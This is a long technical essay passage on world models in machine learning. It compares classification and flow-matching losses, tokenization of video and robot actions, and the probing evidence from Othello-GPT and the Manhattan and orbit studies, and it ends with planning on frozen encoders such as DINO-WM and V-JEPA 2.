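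The drawback is that cross-entropy treats the categories as unordered. It "has no notion of the underlying geometry" (*When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?*, 2026). If the ball lands at +1, the loss depends only on the probability the network gave to +1, so it is the same whether the network put the rest on +2 or on −50.

This turned out to be practical for pixels. Van den Oord and colleagues treated the 256 possible intensities of each colour as unrelated categories, so the network had to learn from the data that 51 and 52 are neighbours. It used 3.06 bits per colour value on held-out pictures, compared with 3.22 for the same network with a continuous output, a mixture of bell curves. A mixture can have several peaks, so the averaging problem probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Van den Oord and colleagues point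 out that the categorical output can take any shape and assigns no probability to intensities below 0 or above 255.

### Why uncertain pixels have to be predicted in sequence

A network that predicts categories can still produce impossible pictures. Suppose the picture of the ball has only two pixels, left and right, and exactly one of them will light up, with equal chance. A network that predicts each pixel separately, without using the value picked for the other, can do no better than give each a 0.5 probability of lighting up.

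| Picture | True probability | Pixels predicted independently | Pixels predicted in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball on the left | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Ball on the right | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| No ball | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Two balls | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Half of the sampled pictures are impossible, even though the probability for each pixel is exactly right. A network trained with squared error would instead produce two half-bright pixels every time. *Prediction Under Uncertainty with Error-Encoding Networks* (2017) similarly points out that in video, averaging the possible outcomes dimension by dimension often gives a picture that is not a valid outcome.

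The chain rule fixes this. The network first gives the left pixel a 0.5 probability of being lit, and the program picks a value. The network then uses that value as an input when it predicts the right pixel, so if the left pixel is lit, the right one gets a probability of 0. The loss is also lower, at 0.69 per picture instead of 1.39.

The practical way to predict a picture is to divide it into pieces, each with a manageable number of options, and predict the pieces in order. Making every complete picture a category would avoid the sequence, but the number of categories grows too fast with the size of the picture. An 8 by 8 board whose squares can each be in seven states has about $10^{54}$ arrangements.

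Some systems save time with a compromise called masked prediction. The network predicts all the missing pieces at once, the program keeps the ones with the highest probability, and the network predicts the rest again using the kept pieces as inputs. Pieces kept in the same round can still contradict each other.

### Cutting images, video and movements into tokens

Generating a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels one colour value at a time would take 150,528 steps. Most token-based systems shorten the sequence with a learned codebook, a numbered list of typical descriptions of image patches. The survey *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure. An encoder turns each patch into a short list of numbers, and the index of the nearest codebook entry becomes the patch's token. If entry 1 is (1, 0) and entry 2 is (0, 1), a patch encoded as (0.9, 0.2) becomes token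 1. A decoder turns the tokens back into pixels.

A language model's architecture can be trained on video in this form almost unchanged. *Emu3.5* (2025) trains a model with a single next-token objective on more than 10 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, mostly frames and transcripts from internet videos. *Unified Driving Tokens* (2026) trains a billion-parameter network on driving video with cross-entropy.

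The codebook loses information. A patch at (1.1, −0.1) also becomes token 1, so the difference between the two patches is lost, and the token may not change if an object moves slightly. The token numbers also don't show which entries are similar. *Orbis* (Mousakhan, Mittal et al., 2025), a study of driving video, found both problems in a token-based predictor. The predictor missed small movements, and at each position it repeated the previous frame's token about 45% of the time, compared with 29% in real video. Copying is a safe prediction when most patches stay the same. Adding a loss term that reflected how similar tokens are reduced the copying but did not eliminate it.

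Robot movements can become tokens too. The simplest method divides the range of each control value into bins. If a gripper can move 50 cm sideways and there are 256 bins, each bin is about 2 mm wide, and the policy can't aim more precisely than that. Ten time steps of a seven-joint arm make 70 tokens, which the network has to generate one after another. *Hermite Curves as Trajectory Priors for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that newer tokenizers such as FAST use fewer tokens by transforming the whole movement first, but that the tokenizer still determines both precision and speed. *HiFlow* (2026) says that learned action codebooks require extra training stages and a separate tokenizer for each kind of robot, and offer no clear benefit when an action is only a few continuous numbers.

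### Predicting without a classification loss

The robot policies in the previous section used flow matching. Flow matching and the closely related diffusion models predict continuous data without categories. They train with squared error, so it is not obvious why they don't predict that the ball goes to 0.

The reason is that they don't predict the outcome in one step. Training takes a real outcome $x$ and some random noise $\epsilon$ and mixes them:

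$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,x + \tau\,\epsilon$$

The noise level $\tau$ runs from 0 (the real outcome) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives $x_\tau$ and $\tau$ and learns to predict $\epsilon - x$. Squared error still makes it average, but only over the outcomes compatible with the noisy value. At high noise levels, both −1 and +1 are compatible. At low noise levels, a value of 0.6 could hardly have come from −1, which leaves only +1.

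To generate a prediction, the program starts from random noise and removes it in steps. We can calculate what a perfectly trained network would do for the ball. This run starts at 0.80 and takes four steps.

| Noise level | Current value | Average of the compatible outcomes | Value after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
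| 0.25 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A run that starts at −0.80 ends at −1. Since positive and negative noise are equally likely, the ball goes left and right equally often, as it should. For a whole frame, the program removes the noise from all the patches together, so the patches can all show the same outcome.

Most current video generators work this way. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) uses one network to generate text by next-token prediction and images, video, sound and robot actions by removing noise. The chain rule doesn't require categories either. *OnlineWM* (2026) predicts video in blocks of 16 frames, each conditioned on the blocks before it, and trains with flow matching. So predicting an uncertain future doesn't require a classification loss.

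Researchers disagree about whether classification is better than predicting continuous values. Mousakhan and colleagues built a tokenizer that can output either codebook entries or the original continuous numbers, and trained a predictor of each kind on driving video. They scored the results by Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which compares the statistics of generated and real videos; lower scores are better. With a plain codebook, the token-based predictor scored 1,331 and the continuous one, which used flow matching, scored 240. With a better tokenizer, which used two codebooks and learned partly by imitating DINOv2, the scores were 533 and 246. Continuous prediction did much better in both cases and depended much less on the tokenizer.

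Parisot, Fernandez Pradier and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Visual Fidelity* that this comparison mixes the effect of the loss with the effect of the information that the codebook discards. They built a simple version of Pac-Man in which tokens lose no information, because each token stands for a two-by-two block of squares and the vocabulary of 2,401 tokens covers every possible block. They trained four small networks on the same games, had each predict 64 steps ahead, and checked every step against the rules. The table shows the percentage of predicted games that had broken no rule by each step, averaged over the 64 steps.

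| Predictor | 1 random ghost | 3 random ghosts | 5 random ghosts | 1 fleeing ghost | 3 fleeing ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token, most probable | 98.5 | 97.3 | 95.8 | 99.2 | 79.4 |
| Next token, sampled | 92.2 | 73.9 | 52.6 | 98.7 | 71.1 |
| Masked tokens, most probable | 99.1 | 96.3 | 93.0 | 99.5 | 74.1 |
| Masked tokens, sampled | 95.2 | 80.0 | 71.4 | 99.0 | 65.4 |
| Flow matching, patch by patch | 69.6 | 47.4 | 27.5 | 94.6 | 64.5 |
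| Flow matching, whole frame | 60.2 | 18.6 | 9.8 | 99.2 | 56.5 |

All the predictors were nearly perfect on the parts of the game that involve no chance. With one ghost that moved at random, flow matching did much worse than tokens. With one that always ran away, which is easier to predict, whole-frame flow matching did as well as any other predictor. This is good evidence that uncertainty was the main reason flow matching did worse, at least for networks this small.

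However, the top row overstates how well that predictor modeled the ghosts. Always taking the most probable token keeps a game legal, but it also makes a random ghost move the same way whenever the same situation recurs. Parisot and colleagues therefore also compared the predicted and true probabilities of three random ghosts' next positions. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap), sampled next-token prediction scored 0.30, the two flow-matching networks 0.33 and 0.34, and sampled masked prediction 0.67. (Even a perfect predictor would not have scored exactly 0, because each estimate used only 32 samples.) By this measure, next-token prediction was only slightly better than flow matching. Masked prediction was much worse, and it was the only kind of token-based predictor that Mousakhan and colleagues tested.

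The same team also tried a simple 3D maze, where flow matching needed more training but nearly caught up. A codebook of only 256 entries made the next frame less exact but did not consistently harm longer predictions. However, the maze has solid colours and no textures, and each result comes from one training run. It seems likely that tokens let a model learn rules that involve chance with less training, and that this advantage shrinks or reverses when small visual details matter, as they do in traffic.

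### Predicting what will happen and predicting what an action will do

A predictor trained only on recordings has to guess what the people in them will do. Its prediction is an average over their likely actions:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_a p(a \mid x_{\le t})\; p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}, a)$$

A video predictor shown a car approaching a junction might predict a left turn because most drivers turn left there. A planner needs to predict what would follow from an action it chooses. NVIDIA trains one network for both jobs by changing which parts of the data are noisy. The network receives only earlier frames for video continuation, while for "forward dynamics" it also receives the actions and predicts the frames that follow them. *DreamDojo* (2026) starts from an existing video predictor and adds the robot's actions as an input, still training with flow matching.

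Adding the action as an input is not always enough. Suppose someone records the weather and people's umbrellas for 100 days.

| Morning sky | Days with umbrellas | Of these, rainy | Days without umbrellas | Of these, rainy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy | 36 | 27 | 4 | 3 |
| Clear | 4 | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| All | 40 | 27 | 60 | 3 |

The best predictions a classifier can make from the umbrellas alone are a 67.5% chance of rain when they are out and a 5% chance when they aren't. But handing out umbrellas every morning would leave the chance of rain at 30%, because the clouds cause both the rain and the umbrellas. In Judea Pearl's notation, $P(\text{rain} \mid \text{umbrella})$ is 0.675 and $P(\text{rain} \mid do(\text{umbrella}))$ is 0.30. Training on the records with either cross-entropy or squared error fits the classifier to the first of these probabilities.

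The same thing can happen with a robot. Suppose the people who recorded the demonstrations could tell which drawers were locked and pulled only the unlocked ones, but the camera images don't show which are locked. Every pull in the data opens the drawer, so a network that takes the pull as an input learns to predict that pulling a drawer will open it. That prediction will be wrong when the robot tries a locked drawer.

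There are two standard solutions. One is to record the common cause. On cloudy days it rains 75% of the time with or without umbrellas, so umbrellas don't improve the predictions of a classifier whose input also includes the sky. The other is to choose actions at random while collecting data, so that nothing hidden can influence them. Parisot and colleagues did this in their Pac-Man game, where every training move was a random choice among the five available, but this is impractical for cars on public roads.

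LeCun's lecture *World Models* defines a world model as a causal model that predicts the outcome of an intervention. Ordinary tests on recordings can be too easy by that standard. Mousakhan and colleagues further trained a copy of their driving predictor on 75 hours of video with motion data, giving it the car's speed and steering as inputs. On 400 five-second clips, the average error in the car's predicted path fell from 5.20 to 2.40. This shows that the network uses the steering input, but drivers had made all of the manoeuvres in the clips, so it doesn't show what the network would predict if a planner evaluated a turn that no sensible driver would make at that point.

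## Whether next-token predictors contain a model of the world

A network might predict the next token well because its features track the situation that produced the tokens, or because it has learned thousands of separate regularities that happen to hold in its training data. Either network can score well on similar new data, but the second is much less useful to a planner, which has to consider actions that nobody took in the training data.

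Researchers have two main ways of telling them apart. The first is to train a probe to read the state from the network's features, as in the robot experiments, and then alter the features until the probe outputs a different state. If the network's predictions change to match the new state, the network was using that information. The second uses only the network's outputs and tests whether, over many different sequences, they could all come from one consistent world.

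### Reading a board from a network that received only moves

The best-known probing experiments use Othello, a two-player game on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on discs all over the board, and one move can change many of them.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of Othello games. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the other four are full from the start). It learned to predict the next move by minimizing cross-entropy loss. The transcripts contain no boards or rules, and nothing in the input indicates which squares are adjacent. One version trained on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20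 million games of random legal moves.

On new games, the network trained on random games gave the highest probability to an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the network trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained one. To rule out memorization, Li and colleagues trained another network without the games that begin with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

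They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's 512 features. A linear probe, which has one layer of weights, did badly, but a probe with two layers did well. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that a linear probe also works if the categories are "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. The table gives the percentage of squares each probe got wrong using features from the network's best layer.

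| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| Two-layer, black/white/empty | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | | | 0.4 |

The choice of categories matters because the players take turns. Suppose a feature is +1 when the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. Then +1 means black on one turn and white on the next, so no fixed weight can convert the feature into a colour.

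A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. To check, Li and colleagues picked a disc and adjusted the network's features, from a middle layer onwards, until the probe's output changed to the other colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing or illegal move as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the features alone. In another 1,000 cases, legal play could never produce the altered board, and the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The network can't have memorized the legal moves for impossible boards, so this is strong evidence that it computes them from its representation of the board.

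Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with a single addition in each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

Here $x$ is the list of features, $d$ is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on one square, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change.

This is mostly evidence about the state, while a world model must also predict how the state changes. Nanda and colleagues came closer to showing this when they found a direction for whether the latest move flipped a given disc. Subtracting this direction reduced the errors from 1.686 to 0.486, measured against the board with that disc unflipped. They also found signs of shortcuts. From about mid-game, the network often reaches the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable, and simpler rules may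 be enough when few squares are empty. The board features still matter at that stage, since altering them in late positions changed the predictions as intended, with 0.112 errors on average.

The basic finding has held up in later work. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report that all seven learned the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy when matching features to the board without supervision.

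### Good directions from an incoherent map

Predicting legal moves is weaker evidence of a world model than it seems. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the game will choose a legal move in more than 99% of states. They prove that a network has recovered all the rules if the next tokens it allows are exactly right after every valid sequence, but the example shows that being nearly right doesn't guarantee this.

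They therefore test whole continuations. If two routes lead to the same place, a network should allow the same continuations after both (the compression test). If two routes lead to different places, the network should allow different continuations wherever the real map does (the distinction test).

The main experiment uses a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets between them. Each training sequence gives a starting point and a destination, followed by directions such as "east" or "north". One network trained on 2.9 million shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides. Another trained on 31 million routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, which imitated traffic. A third trained on 91 million random walks. In the table, 1 is a perfect score.

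| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with noise | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

For new pairs of endpoints, 97% of the routes the first network generated were the shortest possible. But when Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk network was far more robust, and 74% of its routes were still valid when they replaced 75% of its turns.

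They also tried to draw the street map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk network. Fitting all the routes required streets that ran east but were labelled northwest, and flyovers across other streets. They then took correct routes and added random errors at the network's own error rate. The map drawn from these routes looked much more like Manhattan, so the network probably isn't just making occasional random errors while using a correct map.

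These results weaken the case for relying on probes alone. A probe could find the current intersection in all three networks, but the networks' predictions did not depend consistently on where they were. (This part of the study did not alter the features to see whether the predictions followed.)

Some of the low scores seem misleading for the networks trained on shortest routes. Even a perfect predictor of shortest routes would do badly on distinction recall, because that test counts every legal continuation and the predictor would give almost no probability to a legal turn in the wrong direction. The compression test doesn't have this problem. The scores also depend on a threshold, since a continuation counts as allowed if the network gives each of its turns a probability above 1%. A network that gave 2% to a nonexistent street would therefore be scored as having that street on its map.

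Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two Othello networks. The one trained on random games did well on both tests and played almost perfectly after random detours. The championship network did badly on both and failed as soon as there were detours. There were also about 180 times as many random games, so quantity could explain the gap. But in Manhattan, the network trained on noisy shortest routes scored about the same as the one trained on exact shortest routes, despite having ten times as many routes. This suggests that variety matters more. Data from random moves includes the results of actions that a good player or driver would rarely choose.

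Vafa and colleagues also tested eight large language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fully specified the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and its compression score was 0.21. Scores across the eight models ranged from 0.08 to 0.53. All eight date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to current models.

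### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be by fitting ellipses, but only Isaac Newton's laws could explain the forces involved and answer questions about other kinds of motion. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a next-token predictor resembles Kepler's ellipses or Newton's laws in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*.

A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, learned to predict the next positions of planets. Each coordinate was divided into 7,000 bins so that positions could be represented as tokens. Cross-entropy over these bins worked better than squared error on continuous coordinates. The predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

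They then fine-tuned the network to output the force on each planet. Newton's law gives the size of that force:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the sun and the planet, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. If the network had learned to predict orbits using Newtonian mechanics, it should have been able to learn the force from a few examples. But when given the true forces for 1% of the points in our solar system, it predicted the forces for the remaining points poorly.

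In a larger test, the network trained on the sizes of the forces in about 10,000 systems, and a program searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The program found five different formulas for five samples of solar systems, three of which did not contain the distance at all. A simple nearest-neighbour method that received the true masses and distances led to the correct law every time. (The five strange formulas may mean only that the network's predictions were bad, because a search for a formula will return something for any set of numbers.)

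Vafa and colleagues gave the network two labelled points from each test orbit, after which only the distance changed, so it didn't have to learn the planet's mass from positions alone. That might have been impossible, since a planet's mass barely affects its orbit. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with masses drawn from the same range. The force implied by its predictions fell off exponentially with distance instead of with the square of the distance.

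Researchers are still studying the cause of the failure, which *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) calls unclear and takes as its research question. Vafa and colleagues note that an earlier network by Lemos and others, which had Newton's laws of motion built into its design, did recover the law of gravitation.

They also ran a small test on three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, each model received 450 positions, with the force given for ten, and had to predict the other forces. Most of the results were poor. However, they didn't tell the models in the prompt that the numbers were forces, and stronger models have since replaced all three.

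In a different test on Othello, the same study assigned 0 or 1 to each board at random, fine-tuned a network on 100 examples, and checked whether the network gave the same answer for different orders of moves that lead to the same board. A transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.703, no better than an untrained one (0.708). But when the new task was to say which player had more discs on the board, training on moves raised accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6%.

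This result is compatible with the success of the probes, because a network can represent the whole board in its features and still not rely on it when learning something new from a few examples. The linear probes needed about 100,000 training examples, while this test allowed 100.

The networks tended to use a coarser description, treating two boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Networks fine-tuned to output the board itself often produced one with some wrong squares but the correct set of legal moves. This resembles the earlier problem of the cup on the left or right of the gripper. The loss on the next move rewards only distinctions that affect that move. Other differences between the boards may affect later moves, but a transformer can work them out from the earlier tokens when they become relevant.

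### What a capable agent's choices reveal

A mathematical result suggests that some systems can't avoid learning how the world changes. It concerns agents that pursue goals, whatever loss they trained with. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that anyone who can observe how a sufficiently capable agent chooses between goals can work out the transition probabilities of its environment. The proof has these premises:

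- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, every state is reachable from every other, and the agent observes the full state.
- A simple goal is to reach certain states, or take certain actions, now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, such as "open the drawer, then grasp the cup", and the number of goals in the sequence is its depth. A goal can also offer a choice between sequences.
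- The agent is a fixed rule that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action.
- For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability. The number $\delta$ is its failure rate, so $\delta = 0$ means that the agent is perfect.

Suppose we want to know how often a sticky drawer opens when the robot pulls it, and the true answer is 70%. We offer the agent a choice of two bets about ten pulls, with the drawer shut again after each one. The first bet wins if the drawer opens at most $r$ times, and the second wins if it opens more than $r$ times. The agent has to commit to one of them before it starts. These are the probabilities of winning:

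| $r$ | At most $r$ openings | More than $r$ openings | A perfect agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most 8 |

A perfect agent switches bets at $r = 7$ only if the probability of opening is between about 0.65 and 0.74, so one can infer the probability from the agent's choices to within a few percentage points. Using more pulls narrows the range. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. With $\delta = 0.5$, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, because at 6 and 7 the worse bet still has at least half the probability of the better one. One can recover the whole transition model by repeating this for every state, action and result.

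If $P$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate, the theorem limits the error to

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$, where the limit is loosest, it comes to the following.

| Failure rate $\delta$ | Depth 11 | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

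Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible must encode a fairly accurate model if it does so for goals a thousand steps deep. (For nearly perfect agents, the error shrinks faster than the formula suggests.) Rare transitions are an exception because the error can be large compared with a very small probability, so an agent can be competent without encoding an outcome that occurs once in a million pulls.

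At a depth of 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no limit. A second theorem shows that a better proof would not give one either. An agent whose goals concern only the next step can be perfect if it knows just which action is most likely to work. If pulling is more likely than pushing to open the drawer, it pulls, whether pulling works 90% of the time or 10%. Its choices therefore put no limits on the probabilities. An agent with longer goals has to compare plans whose parts succeed at different rates, so the probabilities themselves affect its choices.

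Requiring competence at every goal is demanding, although the proof uses only a small set of goals. Richens and colleagues also tested agents that didn't meet this requirement, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed some goals completely, but the average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as they became competent at deeper goals.

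The theorem shows that the agent's choices encode a model, but not that the agent consults one when it decides, so it differs from evidence that a chess network computes future moves internally. It also doesn't establish that any particular kind of training produces such an agent. Finally, it assumes that the agent observes everything, which isn't true of a robot that can't tell whether a drawer is locked. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the conclusion holds without that assumption.

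Whether the theorem applies to a language model depends on how well the model achieves goals that take many steps. Predicting the next token accurately doesn't satisfy the theorem's premises by itself. The Manhattan network trained on shortest routes was excellent at reaching destinations, but that is a narrow set of goals, and the network did much worse when it had to take a detour.

### Predicting people and predicting events

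Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, rejects the idea that language models have world models. In a 2025 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that a network would have to build a world model to imitate trillions of tokens of internet text. Sutton replied that a world model would let language models predict what will happen, but that they can only "predict what a person would say". In his view, language models imitate people, who do have world models.

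The Manhattan and orbit experiments show that Patel's conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, since a network can imitate well using something much less coherent than a world model. But Othello-GPT shows that a next-token predictor can learn one. The network trained on random games had no human choices to imitate, so it learned from the transcripts how the game works.

A more general reply to Sutton is that text records events as well as opinions. When a transcript contains a command typed into a computer followed by the computer's output, the correct next token depends on what the computer did. The same is true of laboratory results and moves in a game. So predicting what a person would write next often requires predicting what happened.

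A weaker version of Sutton's objection still holds. People write down only some outcomes, and they choose their actions for reasons the text may not mention, like the demonstrators who pulled only unlocked drawers. The networks trained on expert games and efficient routes also recovered less of the underlying rules than those trained on random moves. This suggests that a record of sensible human behaviour can be poor evidence of what other actions would do.

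In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel argued that imitation learning is continuous with reinforcement learning and complements it. On this view, a model can first learn from human text and then correct its predictions by acting and observing the results.

A language model can also be trained directly to predict the results of actions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains one to predict the next state of the environments in which language-model agents work. It says that these environments still lack a general-purpose world model and that research on agents has focused almost entirely on policies. This partly concedes Sutton's point, but the paper treats the missing world model as something a language model can learn to provide.

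## Predicting the results of actions and planning with the predictions

A planner needs a model that it can question about actions nobody has taken yet. Systems built for this usually consist of an encoder, a predictor and a cost. The encoder turns a camera image $o_t$ into features $z_t$. The predictor takes those features and an action and estimates the features of the next image. The cost measures how far a predicted result is from the goal, which is often a photograph of the desired outcome passed through the same encoder:

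$$z_t = \text{enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat{z}_{t+1} = \text{pred}(z_t, a_t), \qquad C = \lVert \hat{z}_H - z_g \rVert^2$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps predicted, $z_g$ holds the features of the goal photograph, and the double bars mean that the cost adds up the squared differences between corresponding features.

The training data are recordings of images and actions. The loss compares the prediction with the features of the image that really came next:

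$$L = \lVert \text{pred}(z_t, a_t) - \text{enc}(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

This loss uses no labels or categories. However, if the encoder trains along with the predictor, the encoder can learn to give every image the same features, and the predictor can then reach zero loss by always outputting those features. Researchers call this collapse. The simplest way to prevent it is to use an encoder that has already learned useful features and keep it frozen.

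### Planning by sampling

Suppose the robot has to push an open drawer 6 cm further in. For simplicity, let the encoder produce just two features, the positions of the hand and the drawer front in centimetres, measured from where the hand starts. The features are (0, 10) at the start. In the goal photograph, the drawer front is at 16 and the hand has pulled back to 6, so the goal is (6, 16). Each action moves the hand forwards or backwards, and the predictor has learned that the hand pushes the drawer front along once the two touch.

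The planner draws random sequences of actions and predicts the result of each. Here are three sequences of two movements:

| Movements (cm) | Predicted features after the first | After the second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6, 0 | (6, 10) | (6, 10) | 36 |
| +14, −6 | (14, 14) | (8, 14) | 8 |
| +20, −12 | (20, 20) | (8, 20) | 20 |

The planner drops the worst sequence and averages the other two, which gives +17, −9. This average has a predicted cost of 5, lower than any of the three sequences. The planner then draws new sequences around the average, with the same spread as the two it kept, and repeats the process. After a few rounds it might reach +16, −10, which has a cost of zero. The robot makes only the first movement, takes a new picture and plans again. If the drawer sticks at 14 cm, the next plan starts from there.

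This procedure is called the cross-entropy method, and repeated replanning is called model predictive control. The first name fits because the planner refits its bell curve by picking the one that minimizes the average of $-\ln p$ over the sequences it kept. This is the same formula as the cross-entropy loss used in classification, applied to continuous movements.

The best plan first raises the cost from 72 to 100, because the 16 cm push leaves the hand 10 cm past its final position. A planner that looked only one step ahead would move the hand to position 6, where the cost is 36, and stay there, because any further movement would raise the cost.

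### World models built on frozen features

In *DINO-WM* (2024), Zhou, Pan and colleagues planned this way with DINOv2, the encoder that was trained on unlabelled photographs and did well in the robot comparisons. They froze the encoder and trained only a predictor, of about 19 million parameters, on its patch features. They tested it in six simulated environments, where the tasks were to steer a ball through a maze, go through a door in a wall, put a two-jointed arm into a given pose, push a T-shaped block, arrange a rope and gather loose particles into a square. The training data for the maze, wall, rope and particles came from random actions, so a demonstrator's hidden knowledge could not distort what the predictor learned about the actions' effects. For the block, they replayed expert demonstrations with varying amounts of noise, so the experts' choices may have had some influence on what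 it learned.

They also replaced the encoder while keeping the planning method the same. This is one of the few studies of planning to include an encoder trained on category labels. The table gives success rates over 50 pairs of starts and goals, except for the last two tasks, where it gives the remaining distance from the goal averaged over ten attempts (lower is better).

| Encoder or model | Maze (%) | Wall (%) | Arm pose (%) | Block (%) | Rope | Particles |
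|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, all patches | 98 | 96 | 92 | 90 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| DINOv2, one summary per image | 96 | 58 | 60 | 44 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| R3M, ResNet-18 trained on videos of people handling objects | 94 | 34 | 40 | 42 | 1.13 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet labels | 98 | 12 | 6 | 20 | 1.08 | 0.90 |
| DreamerV3, own encoder, trained here without rewards | 100 | 100 | 64 | 30 | 2.49 | 1.05 |

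The ResNet trained on labels did far worse than DINOv2's patch features on every task except the maze. Much of that gap probably comes from the ResNet supplying only one list of features for the whole image, rather than from its training on labels. Reducing DINOv2's features to a single summary of the image lowered its score on the block task by 46 points.

R3M is a fairer comparison with the label-trained ResNet, since it is the same kind of network and also gives one list per image. It scored 22 points higher than the ResNet on the wall and block tasks and 34 higher on the arm pose, but was slightly worse with the rope and the particles. With 50 attempts, a gap of around 20 points could be luck, so only the arm result is clear. When Zhou and colleagues moved the walls and doors to positions not seen in training, both models succeeded 40% of the time. The two encoders were also trained on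 different images, so even the arm result doesn't isolate the effect of labels, though it fits the evidence from robot policies that recognition training produces poor frozen features for control.

Success at pushing the block also depended on the amount of experience, rising from 8% with 200 recordings to 92% with 18,500. With block shapes that were not in the training data, the success rate was only 34%, although that was still the best result of any model tested.

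Assran, Bardes and colleagues tried planning with real robot arms in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of video, mostly from the internet. The training hides patches of a clip, and the network predicts their features. The target features come from a copy of the encoder whose weights are a running average of the encoder's own. The prediction errors never adjust the copy directly, which in practice prevents collapse.

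This encoder learns without actions as input, so the researchers froze it and trained a predictor of about 300 million parameters on under 62 hours of recordings of a remotely controlled arm, including failed attempts. They call the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned". They tested it without further training in two laboratories absent from the recordings, and compared it with Octo, a policy that copies demonstrations. In one laboratory, they also ran the same planner on an earlier version of NVIDIA's video generator Cosmos, which they had trained further on the robot recordings.

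| Task | Octo, both labs (%) | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs (%) | Cosmos, lab 2 (%) | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 | 0 | 60 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10 | 65 | 0 | 50 |

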